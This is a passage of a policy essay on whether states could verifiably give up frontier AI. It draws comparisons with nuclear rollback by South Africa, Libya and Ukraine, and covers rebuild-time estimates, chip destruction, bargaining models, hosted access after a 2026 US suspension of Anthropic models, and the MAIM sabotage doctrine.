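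An agreement reached before then would depend on inspectors, cameras and guarded gates, and would be far more intrusive than a company would normally accept. If inspectors still could not tell what some chips were doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off while inspectors checked that they stayed off. That is much easier to verify than what a running chip is doing. But a state that accepted the rule would also lose everything else those chips did.

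## How soon could a state rebuild what it gave up?

A state's rebuild time is how long it would need to regain a capability it gave up if it changed its mind. No agreement can make rebuilding impossible, but arms control can still work if other governments have time to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. If noticing takes three months and responding takes six, a rebuild time of two years is ample and one of two months is far too short.

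### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal, the United States wanted Iran's breakout time to be at least a year, up from an estimated two or three months. The deal lengthened it by cutting the number of working centrifuges and capping Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the breakout time was probably one or two weeks. Building a weapon would take longer, because breakout time covers only the uranium.

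The states that gave up nuclear programs would have needed very different amounts of time to rebuild them. Libya was years from a bomb when it stopped, while South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium and so had already done the slowest part of the work. Mayhew and colleagues describe disarmament as a process that governments have to maintain long after the weapons have gone. It needs enough openness for outsiders to detect rearmament in time, and the political will to act when they do. They add that the measures that inspire the most confidence are also the most intrusive and expensive.

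### Training the model again

Suppose a state deletes every copy of its best model, and other governments somehow know this, but the state keeps its chips, data, code and staff. Its developers could repeat the training run. The new model would not be identical, because training starts from random weights, but it should be about as capable.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative. At the speed the draft treaty assumes, 100,000 H100s would need 58 days for that. The developers would also already know which methods worked, which would save them much of the experimenting. Experiments take up most of the computing that AI companies pay for, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

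So deletion alone gives other governments about two months, no more than they had with Iran before the 2015 deal. To give them longer, an agreement would also have to restrict training, as the draft treaty does by capping it at 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4's training used 500 times that much compute. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year, because developers keep finding better methods and data that let them train equally capable models with less compute.

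### How fast the requirement falls

The usual historical figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who found that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that has made recent models much better at reasoning.

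Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 38 tests on a single scale and assumed that a model's capability, *C*, depends on its training FLOP, *F*, like this:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra computing raises capability, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the FLOP needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). They estimated *k* at 0.168 and Δ*b* at 0.297, which gives a factor of about six.

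The estimate of *k* is the weak point, because it rests on only twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation implies a factor of five a year, the second a factor of four, and the third a factor of 20. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest figures, 16 to 60, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff drafted the treaty. For each of a series of test scores, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training than any earlier model, then measured how fast the required training fell. The median decline across the scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60.

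One pair of models shows why the average is unreliable. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less computing. Scher points out that the methods hadn't improved tenfold in a week, so much of the apparent progress came from xAI using more computing than it needed. Scher's best guess is a factor of 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about 10, with a range of 2 to 50.

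At any of these rates, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would fit under the ceiling after ln(500) / ln(*r*) years, where *r* is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The last column repeats the calculation for 10^22 FLOP, below which the draft treaty requires no approval.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Years until below 10^24 | Years until below 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 6.0 |
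| 16× | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 2.6 |

These times assume that the rate stays constant, research continues somewhere, and the state learns about the results. The draft treaty would ban much of this research, which should slow the fall if the ban worked. The times also assume that test scores reflect real ability, which is doubtful because developers train their models to do well on popular tests.

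The rate may also depend on the size of the run. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and others that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 6 in a tiny run and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. If other improvements also save less in smaller runs, gains measured on the largest models will not fully carry over to runs below 10^24 FLOP, and the times in the table are too short.

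Released models allow a rough check of these estimates. Grok 4 scores 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Less than seven months after Grok 4, in January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2 and took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Grok 4 took 86 times as much, so the computing needed fell faster than any of the estimates. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is a fairer comparison. It scores 150.0 and took perhaps 11 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 used about six times as much as the draft treaty's ceiling, so at Ho and colleagues' central rate, an equally capable model would fit under the ceiling about a year after Kimi K2.5's release.

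### Getting a replacement from someone else

The state might not need to train a model, because it could download an open-weight one such as Kimi K2.5. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A state that deleted one of those closed models might therefore wait about four months for other developers to release an open-weight model as capable.

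Some measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in hacking for a model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and judged it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison using private tests, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. A four-month gap would then be about eight months, still less than the year the Iran deal aimed for.

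The lag depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba and Meta have shown signs of publishing less. It would probably also grow if the leading companies stopped, since the others learn from them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

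A state could also copy a model by training on its outputs, a method often called distillation. It sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output are enough to pass on much of its ability. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the answers of its model Claude.

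A model trained on a stronger model's answers is usually worse than the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A model of roughly the same size trained on its answers scored 62.1 percent, and one with a twenty-fifth of the active weights scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI guesses that copying reduces the computing needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as teachers in the trial-and-error phase of training, partly because it would cost too much. The owner of a strong model can also refuse to sell access to it.

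However, nobody could refuse a state access to its own model before the deletion date. Four billion tokens is roughly 16 gigabytes of text, and at the speeds assumed earlier, sixteen H100s could produce it in a day and a half to two weeks. The state could then delete the weights as agreed and still have the model's answers among its ordinary data. An agreement that let a state keep its data would have to cover text the model had written, and inspectors would find that text as hard to trace as the weights.

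### A matter of degree

The bombs South Africa dismantled would still matter today. AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons have a binary value, since having even the oldest and crudest one changes a country's position, while the value of AI, like that of engines, rises gradually with performance.

Much of what a state gives up with a frontier model is its lead, which doesn't last long. GPT-5 was at the top of Epoch's index when it came out in August 2025. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, and Moonshot had published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. If the US government had made OpenAI delete GPT-5 on the day of its release, anyone could have downloaded a model that did as well on the index eight months later. Other governments would have little reason to offer much in return for such a deletion. To give up something lasting, a state would have to promise to stay behind, and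 it would give up more each year as other countries' models improved.

An old model can still do harm. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. A thief could use that model to attack a target whose software is out of date, without needing the best model in the world.

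AI Frontiers allows for one exception. If superintelligence were built, the first state to have it might gain a permanent advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers calls this idea ambiguous and unproven, but if it is right, even a four-month lead could be decisive, and a state that gave up frontier AI would lose far more than its place in a ranking.

### Destroying chips and chip plants

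Destroying the hardware would delay rebuilding much more than deleting the weights would. The table below gives the time needed to replace a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, depending on how many H100s the state still has. The state can start training at once with its old methods, or wait for better ones and then do a shorter run. The last three columns show the quickest combination of waiting and training, assuming that research continues elsewhere and the state can use it.

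| H100s left | Starting at once | Best timing at 3× a year | At 6× | At 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 19 months | 17 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 3.5 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 | 160 years | 5.6 years | 3.7 years | 2.6 years |

Destroying 99 percent of 100,000 chips would therefore lengthen the rebuild time from two months to between 1.7 and 3.5 years, longer than the Iran deal aimed for. Inspectors could watch the destruction, as they watched crews dismantle thousands of Iran's centrifuges under the 2015 deal. They would still have to worry about hidden chips. According to the table, a secret stock of 10,000 would cut the rebuild time to about a year, but intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size.

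The table also shows that research matters as much as hardware. If methods improve 6× a year, each tenfold cut in chips adds only about 1.3 years, because the methods get better while the state waits. If research stopped everywhere, a state with 1,000 chips would need 16 years. A ban on research would be hard to enforce, since a good idea can fit in an email. A shortage of chips would help, because developers need a lot of computing to find out whether an idea that works in a small run also works in a large one.

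None of this lasts if the state can buy new chips. For a country that imports them, the rebuild time depends on whether exporters refuse to sell and whether smugglers get around them. A country with its own chip plants would have to give those up too. TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona plant to mass production there, with experienced engineers and every supplier available. A state that also had to recreate ASML's chip-printing machines would need far longer. ASML delivered its first prototypes of the current type in 2006, and chipmakers did not use such machines for mass production until more than ten years later. If governments destroyed the plants and the factories that make their equipment, rebuilding could plausibly take a decade or more, though the surviving engineers would know what to aim for and might be quicker.

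Destroying the chips and the plants that make them would be very expensive. At 2025 prices, 99,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, about 90 times what the State Department's disarmament fund had committed to Libya by 2006. The plants cost tens of billions more, and they also make processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Most countries have no such plants, and the most advanced ones are concentrated in Taiwan, so one state could not destroy them on behalf of everyone else. Even if the chips and plants were destroyed, any remaining computer could still run some model, and models that fit on consumer graphics cards have tended to match frontier models within a year.

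## What could persuade a state to give up frontier AI?

To give up frontier AI for more than a few months, a state would have to part with most of its chips as well as its models, and it would want something substantial in return. The table shows what persuaded three states to give up nuclear arms and how other governments behaved afterward.

| | What the state held | Why it gave this up | What others offered | Did the promise hold? |
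|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six complete devices and the HEU core of a seventh | The devices had little military use and stood in the way of ending the country's isolation | No agreed price, but NPT membership and a way back into world trade | Nobody had promised security. Sanctions ended, mainly because apartheid did |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts, two tonnes of uranium gas and bomb drawings | Sanctions, a failing program and perhaps fear of invasion | Diplomatic relations and an end to sanctions, without any guarantee | The rewards arrived, but NATO helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi in 2011 |
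| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads that it could not fire | The cost of keeping them, and the need for Western aid and recognition | Reactor fuel, debt relief, money for dismantling and security assurances | The fuel and money arrived, but Russia broke its assurance in 2014 |

Other governments mostly delivered what they could provide immediately, such as reactor fuel and diplomatic relations, but they behaved much worse later.

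All three states also gave up something they could hardly use, so fairly little was enough to persuade them. They are therefore a poor guide to what a government would want in return for giving up a technology that much of its economy uses.

### Which inducements worked

Political scientists have studied a wider set of states, including some that stopped well short of a bomb. Levite found no single cause of nuclear reversal. He concluded that a state's security situation, its domestic politics and outside incentives all played a part, and that American pressure helped but was not enough by itself.

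Outside pressure can work in good conditions, as it did in South Korea. In 1975 South Korea was buying a French plant that could separate plutonium, and the United States warned that the purchase would put American support at risk. South Korea cancelled the deal early the next year. The United States already had tens of thousands of troops in the country, so South Korea had good reason to trust American protection and to fear losing it. Ukraine had no American troops, and the United States refused to promise any.

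Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compares nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and explains their nuclear choices through domestic politics. Leaders who stake their political survival on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons, because sanctions and alarmed neighbours would damage both. Leaders who depend on protected industries and nationalism have less to lose. Ukraine, which needed Western loans, and de Klerk's South Africa fit this pattern well. Libya fits less well, since after 1999 Gaddafi was courting foreign oil companies while buying centrifuge parts faster than before.

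Solingen's argument suggests that frontier AI would be harder to give up than nuclear weapons. A leader who wants growth and foreign investment has good reason to avoid a bomb but also to want the best AI. Other governments could reverse that incentive only by making trade depend on giving up frontier AI.

Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) puts more weight on what governments think a respectable state does. The NPT made a bomb program something to hide, which mattered to states that cared about their standing. Norms did not stop Libya's secret program, though Gaddafi's wish to be an accepted head of state probably made him easier to persuade to give it up in 2003. Frontier AI has no such stigma. Governments advertise their AI industries, and a state that gave up its models would gain little prestige unless others did the same.

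The most practical findings come from Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), which examines why American pressure on Gaddafi failed in the 1980s but worked after 1999. They conclude that the demand must be proportionate, so that the target can change its policy without losing power, that the two sides must exchange concessions step by step, and that the threat must be credible. They add that success depends on the target's elites, who can shield the leader from outside pressure or pass it on, depending on which suits their interests. In an AI bargain, these elites would include the owners of the models.

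### Two doubts in one bargain

A state that disarms doubts the promises it receives, and the other side doubts that the capability has gone. A simple calculation shows how these doubts interact. The state accepts an offer if

*R* + *pS* > *V*

where *R* is the payment in advance, *S* is the value of the promised security, *p* is the chance that the others keep the promise, and *V* is the value of keeping the capability. The other side pays if

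*qG* > its costs

where *G* is what it gains if the capability has really gone and *q* is its confidence that this has happened.

The numbers in this example are invented. If *V* = 10, *R* = 4 and *S* = 10, the state accepts only if *p* is above 0.6. Raising the advance payment to 8 would lower the threshold to 0.2, so a larger advance payment can make up for less trust. For the other side, a gain of 20 is worth 18 if *q* = 0.9 but only 4 if *q* = 0.2. In the second case, an advance payment of 4 would leave it no profit, even if its promise cost nothing.

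Suppose keeping the promise costs the other side 5. The most it will pay in advance is 20*q* − 5, and the least the state will accept is 10 − 10*p*. A bargain is possible only if the first number is larger.

| | *p* = 0.9 (state wants over 1) | *p* = 0.6 (over 4) | *p* = 0.2 (over 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.9 (others pay up to 13) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| *q* = 0.5 (up to 5) | Possible | Barely possible | Impossible |
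| *q* = 0.2 (nothing) | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

In the top row, the other side is confident enough that the state has disarmed to offer a deal that makes up for the state's doubts about its promise. In the bottom row, no bargain works even if the state trusts the promise completely. AI is in the bottom row or close to it, because a state cannot show that it has deleted every copy of a model. The other side might still offer enough if it thought its survival was at stake, since a gain of 100 is worth 20 even at *q* = 0.2.

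Hidden copies also affect which states accept an offer. Suppose a state plans to keep a secret copy worth 6 of the original 10. It gives up only 4, so it would accept an offer of *R* = 4 with *p* = 0.5, which it values at 9. An honest state would give up 10 and refuse. The other side should therefore become more suspicious when a state accepts a mediocre offer, and *q* falls further. A better offer would attract honest states but would not keep the cheats out. Chip inspections help even if inspectors never find the copy. If a cheating state had so few hidden chips that its copy was worth only 0.5, it would be giving up 9.5 and would also refuse.

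Ukraine and Russia reduced both doubts by exchanging warheads for fuel in instalments. A state could surrender chips in the same way, a few thousand at a time, and stop if the compensation stopped. It could not surrender a model's weights gradually, because deleting nine of ten copies would still leave it with the whole model.

After the last train of warheads left in 1996, Ukraine had nothing more to withhold. A state that deleted its models but kept its engineers and some chips could threaten to start again within months, which would give others a continuing reason to keep their promises. A short rebuild time therefore raises *p*. It also lowers *G*, because the other side would get a pause instead of a permanent change.

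### Giving up a technology with so many uses

The value of keeping the capability, *V*, would be much higher for AI than it was for the bombs. This is the first objection that a commentary in AI Frontiers raises to treating AI like nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the bomb is still the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission. Most uses of AI are likely to be commercial, or military tasks that involve no weapon, such as logistics. The commentary accepts that AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, but notes that having more people with physics doctorates does too, and that degrees are not regulated as weapons.

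Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, rejects parallels with nuclear weapons for a similar reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He argues that losing AI in a diplomatic conflict could weaken a country's defences and also seriously damage its economy if economic processes no longer work without AI.

This objection is strongest against giving up AI altogether, since a state that gave up only its frontier models could keep older ones. A government could tolerate the first year of relying on older models quite easily, but it would have to agree in advance to fall further behind every year after that.

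AI Frontiers would rather work through bodies that already set standards for particular industries, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Nobody would have to give anything up. But standards for aircraft or bank loans would not reassure a government that fears a rival having a powerful model at all, whatever the rival says it uses the model for.

### Guarantees and shared benefits

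A state without frontier AI would want protection from states that still had it. Only the United States and China could now offer much, and each would also be a likely source of the threat. Protection might include help defending the state's computer networks and a promise not to use AI against it. It would be hard to tell whether a state had broken that promise, because the victim of a cyberattack often cannot prove who was responsible. Even Russia's seizure of Crimea, which was visible to everyone, brought Ukraine only consultations and a statement of support.

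A guarantee would be more convincing if it committed the guarantor to act in specific circumstances and if forces or defensive systems were already in place, as American troops were in South Korea. Ukraine is asking for something like this now. Two rivals could instead give up their models together, each gaining security from the other's disarmament, but neither could check that the other had kept no hidden copies.

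Shared benefits are less dramatic but perhaps more dependable. The NPT already promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons. An AI agreement could give a disarming state a share of the income from other countries' models, or access to medicines developed with them. The benefits would arrive every year, so the state would soon notice if they stopped. But governments would struggle to agree on how much to pay. Russia and Ukraine could price the uranium in a warhead because reactor fuel had a market, but nobody knows how much a country would lose by giving up frontier AI.

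### Chips as payment

Chips would be attractive to most states, which cannot make their own. They would also be more dependable than a promise, because a delivered chip keeps working if relations go bad. But chips would shorten the time the state needed to rebuild its models, which would partly defeat the purpose of the deal.

Nuclear diplomats have faced a similar problem. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange for North Korea to receive two power reactors in exchange for freezing its plutonium program. It chose a type that was less convenient for making bomb material than the reactors North Korea already had. The deal collapsed in the early 2000s, and nobody finished the reactors. A chip supplier could not make a comparable choice, because a chip that can run a permitted model can usually run a forbidden one. It would have to insist on monitored data centres instead.

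The supplier might also change the rules after delivery. In January 2025 the US government published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip exports to most of the world, but in May it said it would not enforce the rule. Later that year it relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule and issued another that governs how foreign data centres use American chips after delivery (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power.

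The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. TechCrunch estimates the threshold at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centres already supplying those customers have 90 days to get a licence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) adds that the rule extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

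There may be good reasons for each change, including the smuggling that worries American officials. But a state weighing an offer of chips would still notice that policy had changed direction several times in two years. It would probably want all the chips delivered before it deleted anything, while the other side would probably want the deletion done first.

### Access to models hosted abroad

Hosted access might solve much of the problem of generality. The state would give up its own weights and use another country's model over the internet, so its hospitals and software firms could keep working. The host would keep the weights and could refuse dangerous requests. But the state would rely on the host every day, and the host could cut it off.

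In the bargaining model, a state that gave up 10 units of value, received 4 in advance and was promised only hosted access worth 7 would accept only if that access had more than an 86 percent chance of lasting.

A US government order in June 2026 provides a test. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for every customer that evening, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced.

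The US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models, Fable and Mythos, was by several accounts the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips. The government feared that users could get around Fable's safety restrictions. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that the flaws it had seen uncovered this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. Fable and Mythos ran on a shared cloud service, which made it impractical to sort users by nationality (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

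The Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them "certain trusted partners" in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. Foreign customers had been without the models for about eighteen days, while American organisations had regained some access sooner.

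The interruption showed that a government can remove hosted access in a few hours without warning its allies. But it was short, and Anthropic's older models kept working. It also did not test a disarmament bargain, because no customer had given up its own model in return for access.

The order was probably not aimed at the allies. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls it a hasty response with the only legal tool available, and argues that Washington has better ways to press its friends than shutting down its own most profitable companies. This seems right, but a state that had deleted its own models would suffer as much from a hasty decision as from a hostile one.

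Later events are better evidence of the value of *p*. The European Union's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American initiative for a Western AI supply chain. According to Reiners, his first request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, and he came home without even an informal promise. If an ally could not get a guarantee while joining a project Washington wanted it to join, a rival would be unlikely to get a reliable one for giving up its models.

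The terms of access have also become less clear. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice the companies had previously made. A White House official said that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. By October the administration had an unpublished framework for licensing models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

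European researchers disagreed about what to do. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told a press service that Europe could not compete with the leading American models. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build its own capable models because American ones could disappear at any time. Röttger's approach could also work for a state that had given up its models, provided it still had something the host needed.

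A state that relied on foreign models could reduce the risk of losing access by using hosts in rival countries, since the United States and China would be unlikely to block it at the same time. Governments could also set up an international body to run a capable model for states whose usual supplier had cut them off, much as the IAEA keeps a stock of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot buy reactor fuel for political reasons. The body would need its own chips, a current set of weights, and a promise from the country that supplied them not to interfere. No such body exists, and the weights would soon need replacing, whereas stored uranium lasts for decades.

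For now the episode has made hosted access a weaker inducement. Semafor's *US' Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that European leaders across the political spectrum called for the continent to build its own frontier models. European businesses have been less alarmed, and Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that many still put performance ahead of independence. A single company can reasonably accept the risk of losing access for a few weeks, but a government also has to consider the risk that every company loses access at once during a crisis.

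### The companies that own the models

A government that wanted to give up frontier AI would have to persuade or compel the private companies that own it, and the sums involved are far larger than in the nuclear cases. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. By 1996, the United States had set aside almost $400 million to help Ukraine dismantle its strategic weapons, about 1/2,400 of that value. A government would not need to pay the whole amount, since Anthropic's value includes much besides its best model, but even a small part of it would exceed anything governments have paid for disarmament. In the United States, the owners could also go to court, because the constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation.

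In June 2026, the US government showed how far a state can push the owner of an AI model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove. Anthropic obeyed the formal order within hours, and later agreed to let federal authorities test its new models before release. The company was preparing to go public, so it had a strong interest in good relations with Washington.

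An order lasting eighteen days is much easier to accept than a permanent one. Under a permanent ban, the company would lose its main business and its engineers would look for work elsewhere, perhaps in a country that had not disarmed. The company and its engineers are the elites who, in Jentleson and Whytock's terms, would have most reason to resist outside pressure. They would resist less if their competitors abroad faced the same limits, or if the government bought them out. Sanctions could turn some of them into supporters of a deal. A cloud company that could no longer buy chips or sell to foreign customers might rather lose one model than its market.

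### Threats and sabotage

A government can also make the capability less valuable to keep. If the state expects an attack with probability *t* that would do damage *D*, the value of keeping its models falls from *V* to *V* − *tD*. With a 20 percent chance of an attack that would do 20 units of damage, the 10 in the earlier example falls to 6. The state would then accept the same offer if it thought the promise had more than a 20 percent chance of lasting, down from 60 percent.

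A threat can persuade a state to give up its models only if the threat ends when the state complies. The other side cannot confirm that the last copy is gone, so it may stay suspicious and attack anyway. If the risk of attack is the same whether the state keeps its models or deletes them, the threat gives it no reason to delete them. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons years before 2003, but the United States invaded anyway.

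The best-known proposal for using threats is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It describes a balance called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others with AI would have to expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded.

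A state would begin its sabotage with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and could finally bomb data centres or attack other targets. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on the order of these steps, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want to keep advanced chips away from extremist groups and unpredictable regimes. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states enough leverage to demand inspections of one another's projects.

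MAIM is meant to stop states from building superintelligence, and Hendrycks and his co-authors do not present it as a way to make them give up the models they have. Making a state give up a weapon is usually harder than stopping it from building one, because a state can hold back without appearing to do anything, while giving up a weapon is a public retreat. American and Israeli attacks on Iran have not yet made it hand over its enriched uranium. Sabotage might ruin a training run, but it works poorly against a finished model, because even if an attack destroyed the building, the state could load a backup of the weights onto chips elsewhere.

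Critics doubt that sabotage would work even for its original purpose. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a deterrent threat, as in ordinary deterrence, needs a clear limit that others can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested one such limit, thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, but MIRI thinks this would come dangerously late. AI already helps researchers a little more each year, so a state could approach the limit gradually without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

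MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. A state has to know what its rival is doing before it can make a convincing threat, but it is supposed to learn this from the inspections that the threat would secure. MIRI sees no easy way out, because the state could avoid the problem only by threatening other targets, which comes closer to blackmail or war.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run went wrong could return to a saved version, and one under cyberattack could switch off the power. In the exercises the MIRI essay describes, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept building AI, but more slowly. If superintelligence promised lasting dominance, a delay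 would probably not deter either country.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat of sabotage works only if AI companies' security is strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments spy on and sabotage it. Companies could easily miss this range, particularly because better protection against thieves would tend to keep out spies too.

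*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the doctrine could keep governments safe only if they believed in it. If one government treated sabotage of its data centres as an ordinary act of war, the first attack could lead to a much larger conflict. But the paper accepts that an unrestrained AI race would also raise the risk of escalation, so this danger does not by itself make MAIM the worse choice.

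Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called the proposal's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that others would be defending themselves. It also predicts that norms will change, as they did when governments came to accept mutual assured destruction. This may answer the moral objection, but it does not help a government that cannot see what its rival is building.

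MIRI suggests setting the limits much earlier, on chip factories or large groups of chips, and combining threats with inducements such as shared benefits. That would be closer to how Libya gave up its program. Outsiders can see a chip plant much more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But a state that closed its chip plants would lose most of its computing industry, so the inducements would have to be large.

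Other researchers at RAND would rather reduce the fear that makes states want the best AI. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less from attacking it. If a state could survive falling behind, it would have less need of frontier AI for defence and might give it up for less in return. But it would still want the models for its economy.

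## What does diplomacy lose if AI capability cannot be given up?

A state that accepted a good offer and deleted its models still could not show other governments that no copy remained. Nuclear negotiators have seldom achieved full rollback, but knowing that a state could give up its weapons and be believed affected what they asked for and offered. Negotiators dealing with AI may have to work without that possibility.

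### What rollback did for nuclear talks

Nuclear rollback gave negotiators a clear end point. Ukraine and Russia agreed that the last strategic warhead would leave by 1 June 1996, and on that day both governments knew that it had. With a clear end point, the other side knows when to pay and when to lift sanctions. Deleting a model would not provide one, because doubts about hidden copies would be just as strong afterward. Negotiators could instead aim for a condition that inspectors can keep checking, such as a limit on the number of chips outside monitored buildings. But the state would never finish disarming, and its opponents would always have a reason to hold some sanctions in reserve.

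Rollback also gave fairly weak states something to trade. Ukraine could not fire its warheads, yet it exchanged them for reactor fuel, debt relief and American money. Nobody would offer much for a model's deletion if they doubted it had happened. A government could still trade things that inspectors can check, such as chips, access to its data centres, or a promise not to start a large training run. But that promise has value only if the state could plausibly carry out such a run, so most countries would have little to offer.

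South Africa used disarmament to return to institutions that had shut it out. It lost its seat on the IAEA's board in 1977, and two years later the agency's members refused to seat its delegation. It returned after it had disarmed and apartheid had ended, and in 1995 its diplomats helped broker the indefinite extension of the NPT. An AI treaty that admitted only states without forbidden models would permanently exclude any state that had trained one, because that state could never prove it no longer had a copy. To let such states in, the treaty would have to judge applicants by their conduct, such as several years of open data centres and complete chip records. Some states with hidden copies would get in, but that may be worth accepting if it puts their chips under inspection.

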